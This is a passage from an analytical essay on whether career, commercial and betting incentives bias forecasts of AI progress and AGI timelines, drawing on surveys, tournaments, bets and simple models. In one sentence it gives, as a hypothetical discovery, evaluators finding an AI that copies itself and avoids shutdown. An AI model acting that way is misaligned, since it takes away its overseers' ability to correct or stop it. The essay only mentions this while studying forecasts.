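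Brooks's company makes warehouse robots, and he points out that they work without remote operators. That gives him a commercial reason to define "driverless" strictly, although he was sceptical about self-driving cars anyway.

Gary Marcus has offered to bet on his views, but the one bet described here that was accepted hasn't been decided yet. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2029, and Musk didn't accept. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten difficult tasks, including writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

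At those odds, Marcus comes out ahead on average if his chance of being right is above one in eleven. Even someone who thought AI had a 90% chance of managing eight of the tasks could sensibly have taken his side, so winning the bet would be weak evidence that his timeline is accurate. So far, only some of the tasks look close. One of these is turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's system took 17 hours to do this for its Navier–Stokes proof.

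A smaller disagreement, over when AI will match the best human forecasters, is nearly settled. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Silver makes his living from forecasting, so he had a reason to hope it would take longer.

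de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares today's AI with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection would be just as good if it didn't. A live comparison avoids the problem. In Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin so small that it could easily be chance, although four of the professionals individually beat every AI. Cowen was much closer than Silver, unless progress stops just short of the best people.

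### Do the errors follow the incentives?

The table lists the forecasts whose signed error we can calculate, in years. "At least" means that the event hasn't happened yet or happened at some point before the date used here.

| Made in | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast date | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | Computer is chess champion | 1968 | 1997 | −29 |
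| 1965 | Simon | Machines can do any human work | 1985 | Not by 2026 | At least −41 |
| 2016 | Ford | Ford's own driverless car, without a steering wheel, in ride service | 2021 | Not by mid-2026 | At least −5 |
| 2018 | Brooks | Driverless taxi with free choice of stops | 2032 or later | 2025 or earlier, with remote helpers | At least +7 |
| 2019 | Musk | A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Not by mid-2026 | At least −6 |
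| 2021 | Contest forecasters | About 50% on MATH | 2025 | 2022 | +3 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | AI solves a long-unsolved maths problem | 2050 | 2026 | +24 |
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project | AI as advanced as it was in December 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 | −0.25 |
| 2025 | Expert panel | AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem | About 2037 | 2026 | +11 |
| 2026 | Tao | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2050 | 2026 | +24 |

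The pattern of past errors fits the incentive explanations, but it could also arise because the groups were answering different questions. The businessmen predicted dates that were too early, while the professors and the best-known sceptic predicted dates that were too late. Since 2016, the forecasts that were too early have mostly been about cars, hospitals and jobs, and the ones that were too late have mostly been about mathematics and tests. Companies make promises about products because they sell them, whereas professors and forecasting tournaments ask about tests because tests are easy to score. If AI has simply advanced faster in mathematics than on the roads, we would see the same table even if nobody had any incentives.

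Older evidence is consistent with this. A researcher at Open Philanthropy scored a set of forecasts and found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Brooks's record also fits, since he was too optimistic about spaceflight and city planning.

In a survey of 421 forecasters for 2025, analysed by Epoch AI, the median forecast for AI revenue was too low. It put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Most respondents expected human-level AI soon, so a bias toward hype should have made their forecasts too high. On five technical benchmarks, their forecasts were too low on two, slightly too high on one, and almost exactly right on the other two. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did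 about as well as those who expected it later.

To separate the effect of incentives from the effect of the subject, we need forecasters with different incentives to answer the same question, as superforecasters and AI experts did in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters have little career stake in AI, so if incentives caused most of the late errors, they should have been closer to the truth than the experts. They were further from it, and gave the Olympiad result about a quarter of the probability that the experts did.

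People can predict dates for AI advances that are far too late without dreading AI, working in an AI department or selling a sceptical newsletter. Superforecasters' results on green technology suggest a simpler cause: they tend to expect less change than specialists do. This is usually a good habit. Over all 38 questions in the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that assumed nothing would change. But the habit works badly for a technology that is improving very quickly.

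The tournament's results don't rule out pressure on the experts toward late dates. The experts knew more about AI than the superforecasters, which should have helped them, and some may have wanted AI to be important, which would have pushed their forecasts toward earlier dates and, by luck, closer to the truth. Pressure toward late dates could still have made their forecasts less accurate than their knowledge allowed. The results aren't enough to separate these effects.

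The survey of AI researchers gives slightly better evidence about embarrassment. Its respondents knew their answers would be anonymous, so they had little reason to hide an early date from their colleagues, yet their forecast for the unsolved maths problem was still 24 years too late. That makes it hard to explain the error as a gap between their private and public forecasts. Fear of ridicule could still have affected what they believed, as Latané and Darley's explanation of the smoke-filled room would suggest.

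There are also fewer separate errors here than the tables suggest. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all depend on how quickly language models learned to reason, so a forecaster who misjudged that would get all four wrong. If *n* errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four errors and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. The Millennium problems continue the same trend. In effect, forecasters of nearly every kind made one big mistake about how quickly AI would learn mathematics, and several smaller ones about how soon it would change the physical world.

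None of this shows how their AGI forecasts will turn out. An AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis may still be unable to do most office jobs, so someone could forecast the proof too late and the office work too early. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions barely correlated with people's views about long-term risks.

One of the tournament's remaining questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

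## Can an incentive's effect be measured apart from the evidence?

We can't measure an incentive's effect from forecasters' past errors, because forecasters with different incentives usually differ in knowledge too. The ideal experiment would randomly assign young scientists to AI companies, universities and safety groups, give them all the same evidence, and compare their forecasts ten years later. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers have run some easier tests, usually while studying something else.

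### Comparing groups with different stakes

The simplest test is to ask people with different stakes the same question. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when high-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The table shows the median answers.

| Group | 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
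| People at conferences on AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

People who go to AGI conferences have more reason than most to hope that AGI is near, and the date by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving was 8 to 10 years earlier than the other groups' dates. But the Greek researchers gave both the earliest 10% date and the latest 90% date, so they were less certain than the other groups rather than simply more cautious.

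AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* shows a larger gap in a collection of published predictions. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, and 2101 for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. This last group had the least at stake but probably also knew the least, so we can't treat their date as the unbiased one.

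AI Impacts points out that self-selection could produce such a gap even if every forecaster were unbiased. Suppose AI researchers' honest guesses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, and the fifth with the earliest guesses go into AGI research because they think it will succeed soon. Their average guess will be 17.5 years earlier than the average of the rest, which is almost the same as the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

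Differences in knowledge cause the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Experts in forecasting AI put the chance at 20%, and superforecasters at 8%. As in the 2022 tournament, greater knowledge and a wish for AI to be important would each have raised the experts' estimate.

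Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts about AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents said when people should build AGI and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that it was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Academics averaged 3.18, industry researchers 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86. Most of the safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", so if dread made people expect what they would prefer, they should have agreed with the statement more than the others did. But the survey included only ten safety researchers, and people who think AGI is too far away to worry about are unlikely to become safety researchers.

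We can avoid comparing professions by looking at individuals. If people believe what they wish, those who want AGI later should tend to say it is far away. Field found a correlation of 0.09 in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The reported significance level implies about 80 answers, so the true correlation probably lies between 0.13 in the direction of wishful thinking and 0.30 in the opposite direction. A strong link therefore looks unlikely, at least among the tenth of invited experts who replied. Wishful thinking could still have a weak effect that the correlation hides, because people who think AGI is far away may see no harm in hurrying, which would push the correlation the other way.

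Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey that seems to point the other way. AI researchers who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour developing AI quickly. But researchers can believe AGI is inevitable without expecting it soon, and those who think nobody can stop it may see little point in delay.

The AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, polled 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of the field. About two thirds were academics and 19% worked in corporate research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about methods rather than dates, although the result is often taken as evidence of long timelines. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% picked reasoning and 31% picked embodied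 AI, which includes robots, and the chapter on embodied AI includes a warning that its respondents selected themselves. We would need separate figures for academics and company researchers to learn anything about incentives from the 76%, and the same problems of knowledge and self-selection would remain.

Comparing groups of forecasters can at least put an upper limit on how much of their disagreement a shared incentive explains. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public how likely AI progress was to be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030. The average probability of slow progress was 38.6% among economists, 40.8% among the public and 45.0% among superforecasters. Among the AI experts, though, the middle half of the answers ran from 16.5% to 60%. People's forecasts depend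 little on where they work, so an incentive that everyone in a profession shares can't be the main reason people disagree. It could still shift everyone's forecast by a similar amount, and comparing groups wouldn't reveal that.

Differences in temperament can also look like the effect of an incentive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses forecasts in which the people most worried about AI also gave a higher probability to a genetically engineered pandemic. It suggests that pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophic risk, and that their work gives them little feedback to correct their pessimism. A study comparing safety researchers with other people could mistake this general pessimism for an effect of their jobs.

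### Following people who change jobs

When a professor joins an AI company, her incentives change but her temperament doesn't. Suppose professors who accept such jobs move their median forecasts from 2045 to 2035 over two years, while colleagues who turn down similar offers move theirs from 2045 to 2041. Joining a company would then account for six years of the ten-year shift.

But those six years would include whatever the professors learned inside. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. A former employee of a leading AI company told them that company researchers' views came largely from "first-person experience of how fast things have gone".

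People leaving a company provide a better test, because they lose the salary and the like-minded colleagues but remember what they saw. If their forecasts moved later within a few months, we could suspect that working there had made them earlier. But they may keep their shares, and some leave because they have already changed their minds. Others leave to warn the public, which gives them a new reason to prefer early dates.

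Four of the people Field and colleagues interviewed had left leading AI companies. They had mixed views on whether there was a clear path to automating AI research, whereas current employees mostly thought there was. Leaving may have weakened a belief that the company had encouraged, or doubters may have been more likely to leave. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't tell which had happened.

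The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could do better, since it surveys the same people every month for three years, but it would need many panellists to change jobs. If 15 moved from universities to companies, and each person's median forecast typically shifted by 10 years for unrelated reasons, the average change would have a standard error of about 2.6 years, so only an effect of five years or more would stand out clearly.

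### Comparing private and public answers

Field and colleagues promised their participants anonymity, and some described things that academics feel unable to say. A PhD student said that a researcher who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher recalled that people in universities avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, while managers at the company encouraged it. More sceptical participants, by contrast, said that AI companies exaggerate because they answer to investors rather than reviewers.

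AAAI's report also traces researchers' reluctance to speculate about the future to the AI winters. This is better evidence than an outsider's suspicion because leading members of the field are describing their own habits. But avoiding predictions is different from predicting a late date, and neither the report nor the interviews compare the same person's private and public statements.

An experiment could measure how an audience affects forecasts by telling a random half of the respondents that their names and forecasts will appear online and promising the other half anonymity. Any difference between the groups' average forecasts, beyond chance, would come from expecting an audience. AI Impacts' surveys can't show this effect because they promised every respondent anonymity. That anonymity encourages honest answers, but it also prevents anyone from comparing them with the respondents' public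 statements.

A "list experiment" protects respondents who don't trust a promise of anonymity, and it would suit Alexander's suggestion of asking researchers what they feel uncomfortable saying. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only *how many* they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "I expect AGI within ten years". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40% of researchers hold the extra belief, though nobody can tell which ones. If only 25% say so when asked openly, about another 15% are hiding it.

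The method needs a large sample. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, splitting a survey the size of AAAI's into two groups gives the 40% estimate a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is too large to detect that 15% of people are hiding their view. With 2,000 respondents, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would miss people who had come to believe the respectable date.

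### Do people predict AGI within their own lifetimes?

Some also suspect that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The writer Kevin Kelly called a general version of this the Maes–Garreau law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* retells the story behind it, which Kelly heard from Rodney Brooks, that the computer scientist Pattie Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Each date fell close to the predictor's seventieth birthday, but nobody kept the data.

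In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They estimated the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions and found that only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around each predictor's expected death, about nine would have fallen that close by chance.

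AI Impacts took a different approach with a later version of the same data, measuring the correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own life, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about 50 years and a 70-year-old about 10, so the correlation would be strongly negative. It was actually almost zero, at −0.017.

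These results count against only one kind of wishful thinking, in which people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save their lives. Someone who hopes AI will save her life would prefer 2035 to 2060, and someone who dreads AI might predict that it will come after her death. Neither bias would necessarily produce a cluster of predicted dates near death. AI Impacts also notes that human-level AI wouldn't save lives as directly as mind copying might. It suggests checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. Field's correlation is a rough version of this check, since it relates the date people want to whether they think AGI is far away.

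Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that experts predict AI in 15 to 25 years, soon enough to make their work matter but too late for a failed prediction to embarrass them during their careers. They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, and called this weak evidence for the theory.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, later found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each predictor reached a date as a list of who was an expert, so the 62 predictions weren't simply those of experts. The mistake invalidated their claim that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but not the lifetime test, which didn't use the column. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again and found that 54% of those by AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people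 outside both AI and futurism.

So AGI researchers do seem to favour dates that are conveniently far away. But a forecaster can honestly keep saying "20 years" for decades. If she thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, each year without AGI leaves her expected wait unchanged. To distinguish her from someone protecting a reputation, we would have to check whether her forecast changes when the evidence changes.

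### Paying for accuracy

Payments could reveal how far experts shade their public answers. Suppose an expert states a probability *q* that AI will pass some test within a year, and a researcher pays her

M × [1 − (q − x)²]

where M is the maximum prize and *x* is 1 if the AI passes and 0 if it doesn't. With no other incentive, she earns most on average by stating her real probability, *p*. If sounding alarmist costs her R for each unit of probability she states, her best answer is

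q = p − R/(2M)

Doubling the prize halves the distortion. The researcher could therefore measure the distortion without asking experts to admit to it, by offering a random half of a group $100 and the other half $200. If the averages were 0.30 and 0.35, the distortion would be 0.10 at the lower prize and 0.05 at the higher one, and the experts' real average would be 0.40.

The calculation fails if a larger prize also makes people study the question harder, because that changes their real probability too. It also measures only what people report, and in the shock experiments larger payments mostly failed to correct what people saw. Forecasters would also have to wait years for the prize. At 5% interest, $1,000 payable in 2050 is worth about $310 today, too little to persuade a professor to risk her reputation. Researchers could pay her immediately for guessing what a second group of forecasters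 will answer, but then she would earn most by sharing that group's biases.

Karger and colleagues paid the experts in their survey $100 an hour and promised ten $500 prizes for the most insightful explanations, but they didn't pay for accuracy. The prizes should produce better arguments, though they could also reward people for sounding convincing. The 2022 tournament did reward accuracy, but to measure the rewards' effect, its organisers would have needed a randomly chosen group to answer the same questions without them.

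### Making opponents work together

If two people disagree only because they have seen different evidence, they should converge when they share it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

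They mainly discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or something comparably bad. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused even these changes. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

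One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the worried experts had more at stake than the superforecasters. If the experts are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate to 2 or 3%. That may be true, but the superforecasters hardly changed their estimates either, so people can evidently hold on to a forecast through 80 hours of argument even when their careers don't depend on it.

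Sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the worried group gave it 88%. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. With such a distant deadline, people can give similar answers even if they disagree widely about timing, since those with medians of 2035 and 2070 could both say 90%. The two groups disagreed greatly about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

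The institute traced much of this disagreement to broader assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Motives might still influence which starting point a person finds natural, and the institute raised motivated reasoning as a possible reason the groups did not converge. But it chose people because they disagreed strongly, and it found the worried ones through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community. The two groups probably differed in many ways before they had any stake in AI.

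The project may provide a better test in 2030. Participants estimated how much particular discoveries would change their minds, such as the evaluators at METR finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer to even one of the best of these questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average, but the institute could still compare the changes people predicted with the changes they make. If someone said that a discovery would triple her estimate, then finds a reason to ignore it when it happens, she is behaving as we would expect a motivated reasoner to. But she might have learned something since that makes the discovery less alarming, in which case she should have to say what she learned.

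### Why bets lean late

People who bet against their own beliefs can expect to lose money, but a bet on AGI has its own bias. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by some date, and a bettor thinks this has probability *p*. In a share *d* of the worlds where AGI arrives, money is worthless to her because she is dead or AI has made everything nearly free.

If she pays a price *x*, she gains 1 − x when AGI arrives and money still matters, and loses *x* when AGI doesn't arrive. In the remaining worlds she neither gains nor loses anything she cares about. She breaks even when

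p(1 − d)(1 − x) = (1 − p)x

which gives

x = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.4 and d = 0.5, the price is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A reader who mistook the price for her probability would think she expected AGI much later than she does.

The table shows how the distortion grows with *d*. The last column is based on the assumption that every bettor has a median of 2036 and thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't already.

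| Share of AGI worlds where money is worthless | Price she will pay if her probability is 40% | Year by which the price reaches 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 cents | 2036 |
| 25% | 33 cents | 2039 |
| 50% | 25 cents | 2042 |
| 75% | 14 cents | 2050 |
| 90% | 6 cents | 2061 |

If we knew *d*, we could undo the distortion by dividing the odds implied by the price by 1 − d. But the people who most fear AGI probably have the highest *d*, so a market gives their forecasts the least weight. Sites that award points instead of money have some of this problem too, since a good forecasting record may not be worth much after AGI either.

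Some bets are biased toward shorter timelines instead. A programmer who expects AGI to take her job may need money more if it arrives, so a contract that pays out in that case works as insurance. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her then, she will pay up to 57 cents for a $1 contract that she thinks has a 40% chance of paying out.

Bets on earlier milestones avoid most of the problem. Marcus and Brundage bet on AI's performance on ten tasks by the end of 2027, when a charity should still be able to use the winnings.

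Another solution is to pay the person who expects AGI soon up front. She receives $1 now and promises to pay back more at an agreed date if there is still no AGI. If she thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by then, she should be willing to promise up to $1.67, ignoring interest, because she has only a 60% chance of having to repay. The value of money after AGI no longer matters, since she can spend the dollar before AGI arrives.

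Such loans could expose a gap between public and private forecasts. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance should promise no more than $1.11. If she tells journalists 10% but promises $1.60, either she expects AGI sooner than she admits or she badly needs the cash. Offering her an ordinary loan at the same time would help distinguish between these explanations.

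## Do the incentives on the two sides cancel?

The pressure on companies to exaggerate and the pressure on professors to hold back need not be equally strong, so the truth need not lie midway between their forecasts.

### What cancelling requires

Incentives cancel when the net bias is zero. Suppose incentives distort forecaster *i*'s date by bᵢ years, with a positive number meaning too late, and she gets a share wᵢ of the total weight. The net bias is

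B = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Taylor was right that one pressure doesn't negate another, since every term *b* in the weighted sum B can be large even when B is zero. But B has no definite value until someone chooses the weights.

Opposing pressures can cancel within one person. If dread adds three years to a safety researcher's forecast and the wish to do urgent work subtracts three, she gives the date the evidence supports, and readers can rely on her forecast alone. If half of all safety researchers give dates three years too late and half give dates three years too early, the group's average is right, but a journalist who phones one of them still gets a wrong date. In the public debate, professors whose forecasts are too late can balance executives whose forecasts are too early, but only for a reader who gives each group the right weight.

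Even in a single forecaster, opposing pressures can cancel at the median and still distort the rest of the timeline. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of AGI by 2029, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2075. The forecaster resists dates in the next few years out of dread, and dates after her retirement because she wants to matter, so she reports 2032, 2036 and 2055. Her median is right, but she is too confident, and anyone who relies on her forecast to prepare for an early arrival will underestimate its probability.

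### The same incentives with different weights

The table gives invented distortions for four groups and two ways of weighting them. The first roughly follows each group's size, and the second how much public attention it gets.

| Group | Distortion (years) | Share of people | Share of attention | Contribution by headcount | Contribution by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | +5 | 80% | 10% | +4.0 | +0.5 |
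| Safety researchers | −2 | 5% | 25% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| AI company staff | −4 | 10% | 55% | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Sceptics | +10 | 5% | 10% | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Net bias | | | | +4.0 | −1.2 |

The incentives are the same in both cases, but the average forecast is four years too late when weighted by headcount and more than a year too early when weighted by attention. Putting 23% of the weight on the headcount average and 77% on the attention average would make the incentives cancel almost exactly.

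The headcount-weighted net bias comes entirely from the academics, because the other three contributions add up to zero. The sign of the attention-weighted net bias depends on the company staff. If their distortion were −1.8 years instead of −4, that bias would be about zero.

Surveys usually publish medians, which increases the gap between the headcount and attention weightings from about five years to nine. If everyone would have given the same date without incentives, the median weighted by headcount is an academic's forecast, five years later than that date, and the median weighted by attention is a company employee's, four years earlier.

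Real collections of forecasts also have weights, though nobody chose them. AI Impacts invited anyone who had recently published at leading venues to take its 2023 survey, which is close to a headcount of researchers. Published statements are closer to the attention weighting. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 41 statements made since 2000 in one collection. AGI researchers made 13 of them, almost a third, though they were a small part of the field. Other AI researchers made 16, futurists made 6, and everyone else made 6.

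### Right on average, wrong one by one

For any set of forecasts of the same date,

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

If the average error is zero, the average squared error equals the variance of the errors. In the mixed weighting where the invented incentives cancel, the average squared error is about 23, so a typical forecast is still off by about 4.8 years (the square root of 23), and every forecast is off by at least two years.

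| Weighting | Net bias (years) | Variance | Typical individual error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | +4.0 | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| Attention | −1.2 | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Mixed | 0 | 23.3 | 4.8 |

The typical individual error is about five years in every row. Cancelling helps people who average the forecasts, but not a minister who has one adviser.

The social scientist Scott Page calls a rearranged version of this equation the diversity prediction theorem. It implies that the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that this is much weaker than the claim that a crowd is wiser than its members, which is how people sometimes read the theorem. The crowd can still do worse than most of the people in it. For example, if nine forecasters are exactly right and a tenth is 50 years too late, their average is five years too late,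 which is worse than nine of the ten forecasts.

Yudkowsky goes further in *The Error of Crowds*, noting that the equation is a tautology that would hold even if someone used the experts' body weights to predict the price of oil. The equation also depends on squaring the errors, which makes a large error much worse than a small one. Suppose the harm grows with the square root of the error instead, because once a plan has missed AGI by a few years, missing it by a few more hardly matters. If two forecasters are one and nine years too late, picking one at random does 2 units of harm on average (the mean of 1 and 3), while using their average, which is five years too late, does about 2.2. With this measure of harm, averaging can do worse than picking at random when the forecasters err on the same side.

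Forecasters can also reduce their individual errors by converging. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the same equation before and after a discussion. Any change in average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in variance. If everyone in the mixed weighting adopted the group's average, their errors would fall to zero, but in the headcount weighting they would all be four years too late, and readers would see no disagreement that might make them doubt the forecast. The sceptics and worried experts who argued for eight weeks in 2023 barely converged, so discussion may have little effect either way.

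### When two sides are better than one

Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call it "bracketing" when two estimates fall on different sides of the truth. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040, and two forecasters had predicted 2035 and 2049. Their errors are 5 and 9 years, an average of 7, but the average of their dates, 2042, is off by only 2. If they had predicted 2045 and 2049, their errors would also be 5 and 9, but the average date, 2047, would be off by 7, which is no better on average than picking one of the two forecasts at random.

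If two forecasters ever bracket the truth, with one too early and the other too late, the average of their forecasts will have a smaller error over all the questions than the two forecasters have on average, as long as we measure errors in years or squared years. Larrick and Soll found in experiments that many people wrongly thought the average would be no more accurate than a typical judge, though they made this mistake less often when the bracketing was easier to see.

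Opposed incentives make it more likely that forecasts fall on both sides of the truth, so some of their errors may cancel when a reader averages them. But a shared mistake can put both groups' forecasts on the same side. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, so an average of the two groups' forecasts would have been more accurate than the superforecasters' and less accurate than the experts'. Over all 38 questions, though, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasters.

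The errors also have to be reasonably independent. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) describes Robin Hogarth's 1978 result that a panel of less expert but independent judges can beat a panel of more expert judges who make the same mistakes. Suppose ten company researchers each have a typical error of 8 years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The average of their forecasts has a typical error of 7.2 years. If four outsiders each have a typical error of 12 years but their errors are uncorrelated, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 6 years. Someone who has already heard from five people at one AI company will probably learn more from a professor than from a sixth person at that company.

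### Consulting experts with known motives

Averaging treats a forecast as a number and ignores why the forecaster gave it. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, study what a decision maker can learn by thinking about motives. In their model, two experts know the truth, want the decision maker to lean one way or the other, and speak in turn. They prove that

- if both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helps
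- if they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps
- one round of advice never reveals the whole truth, but with opposed experts, a longer debate that allows rebuttals can.

Opposed experts help because each can expose the other's exaggerations. A reader can also learn more from an expert who speaks against her own interest. The expert in the earlier example, who had an incentive to say "after 2040", would say "before 2040" 25% of the time when it was true and only 10% of the time when it was false. Hearing "before" from her should therefore raise an undecided reader's probability of an early arrival from 50% to 71%, whereas hearing "after" should barely change it.

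The proofs don't carry over directly to AGI, because nobody knows when it will arrive. A professor whose sincere forecast is ten years too late can't reveal the true date under questioning. The decision maker also has to know which way each expert leans, which is hard to tell for a safety researcher who feels both dread and urgency. The model fits company executives best, since they know things about unreleased AI that outsiders don't, and most people can guess what they want investors to believe. For executives, the model supports letting a well-informed critic reply and then letting the executive answer.

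### How strong is each pressure?

The table lists the pressures on each group. "Strength of evidence" refers to evidence that a pressure changes forecasts, which is usually weaker than evidence that the pressure exists.

| Group | Toward later dates | Toward earlier dates | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Dread, slow projects, fear of crying wolf | Wish to do urgent work, campaigns for a pause | Weak both ways: experiments on fear used shocks and small losses, and a survey found no clear link between the date people wanted and how near they thought AGI was |
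| Academics | Fear of ridicule, memory of AI winters | Grants and jobs in a growing field | Moderate that some avoid the subject, weak that they change their dates |
| AI company staff | Fear of regulation, need to sell today's products | Investment, recruitment, agreement with colleagues | Moderate for executives' public promises, weak for private beliefs |
| Sceptics | Readers who enjoy doubt, rival methods, past statements | Rival companies that need results soon | Weak: the best-known ones were sceptics before they had these incentives |
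| Forecasters on prediction sites | Rewards that may be worthless after AGI | Credit that comes sooner if the event does | Fairly strong for the early push on short questions, untested on AGI |

The evidence in the last row is the most direct. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) starts from the fact that Metaculus awards points as soon as a question resolves. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" tomorrow but can't resolve "no" until 2030. A forecaster who prefers to get points sooner therefore has a reason to favor "yes".

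Let *p* be her real probability that the event happens by the deadline, *e* the part of it that falls early, and *r* how much extra she values an early reward. Under a standard scoring rule, her best answer is

q = (p + e·r) / (1 + e·r)

Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 30% chance overall, including a 20% chance that it happens early. If she values early points twice as much as later ones (r = 1), she should report 42%.

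After adjustment for topic, 202 experienced forecasters gave about 70% to events with a fixed date that happened 70% of the time. The same forecasters gave 79% to events that could happen at any time before a deadline and also happened 70% of the time. On a small set of questions worded so that an early event would mean "no", their forecasts were too low instead. An incentive explains this better than a general habit of expecting change.

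Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger effect on long-range questions, but the typical forecast they studied was for only about four months ahead, and only 2 to 3% of the forecasts were about AI. The effect on AGI forecasts also depends on how they are phrased. An impatient forecaster has a reason to say "AGI by 2050", because it can be proved right in any year before then but can't be proved wrong until 2051. The same forecaster has a reason to avoid saying "No AGI before 2030", because it can be proved wrong tomorrow but can't be proved right until 2030.

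### A net push toward late dates, or early ones?

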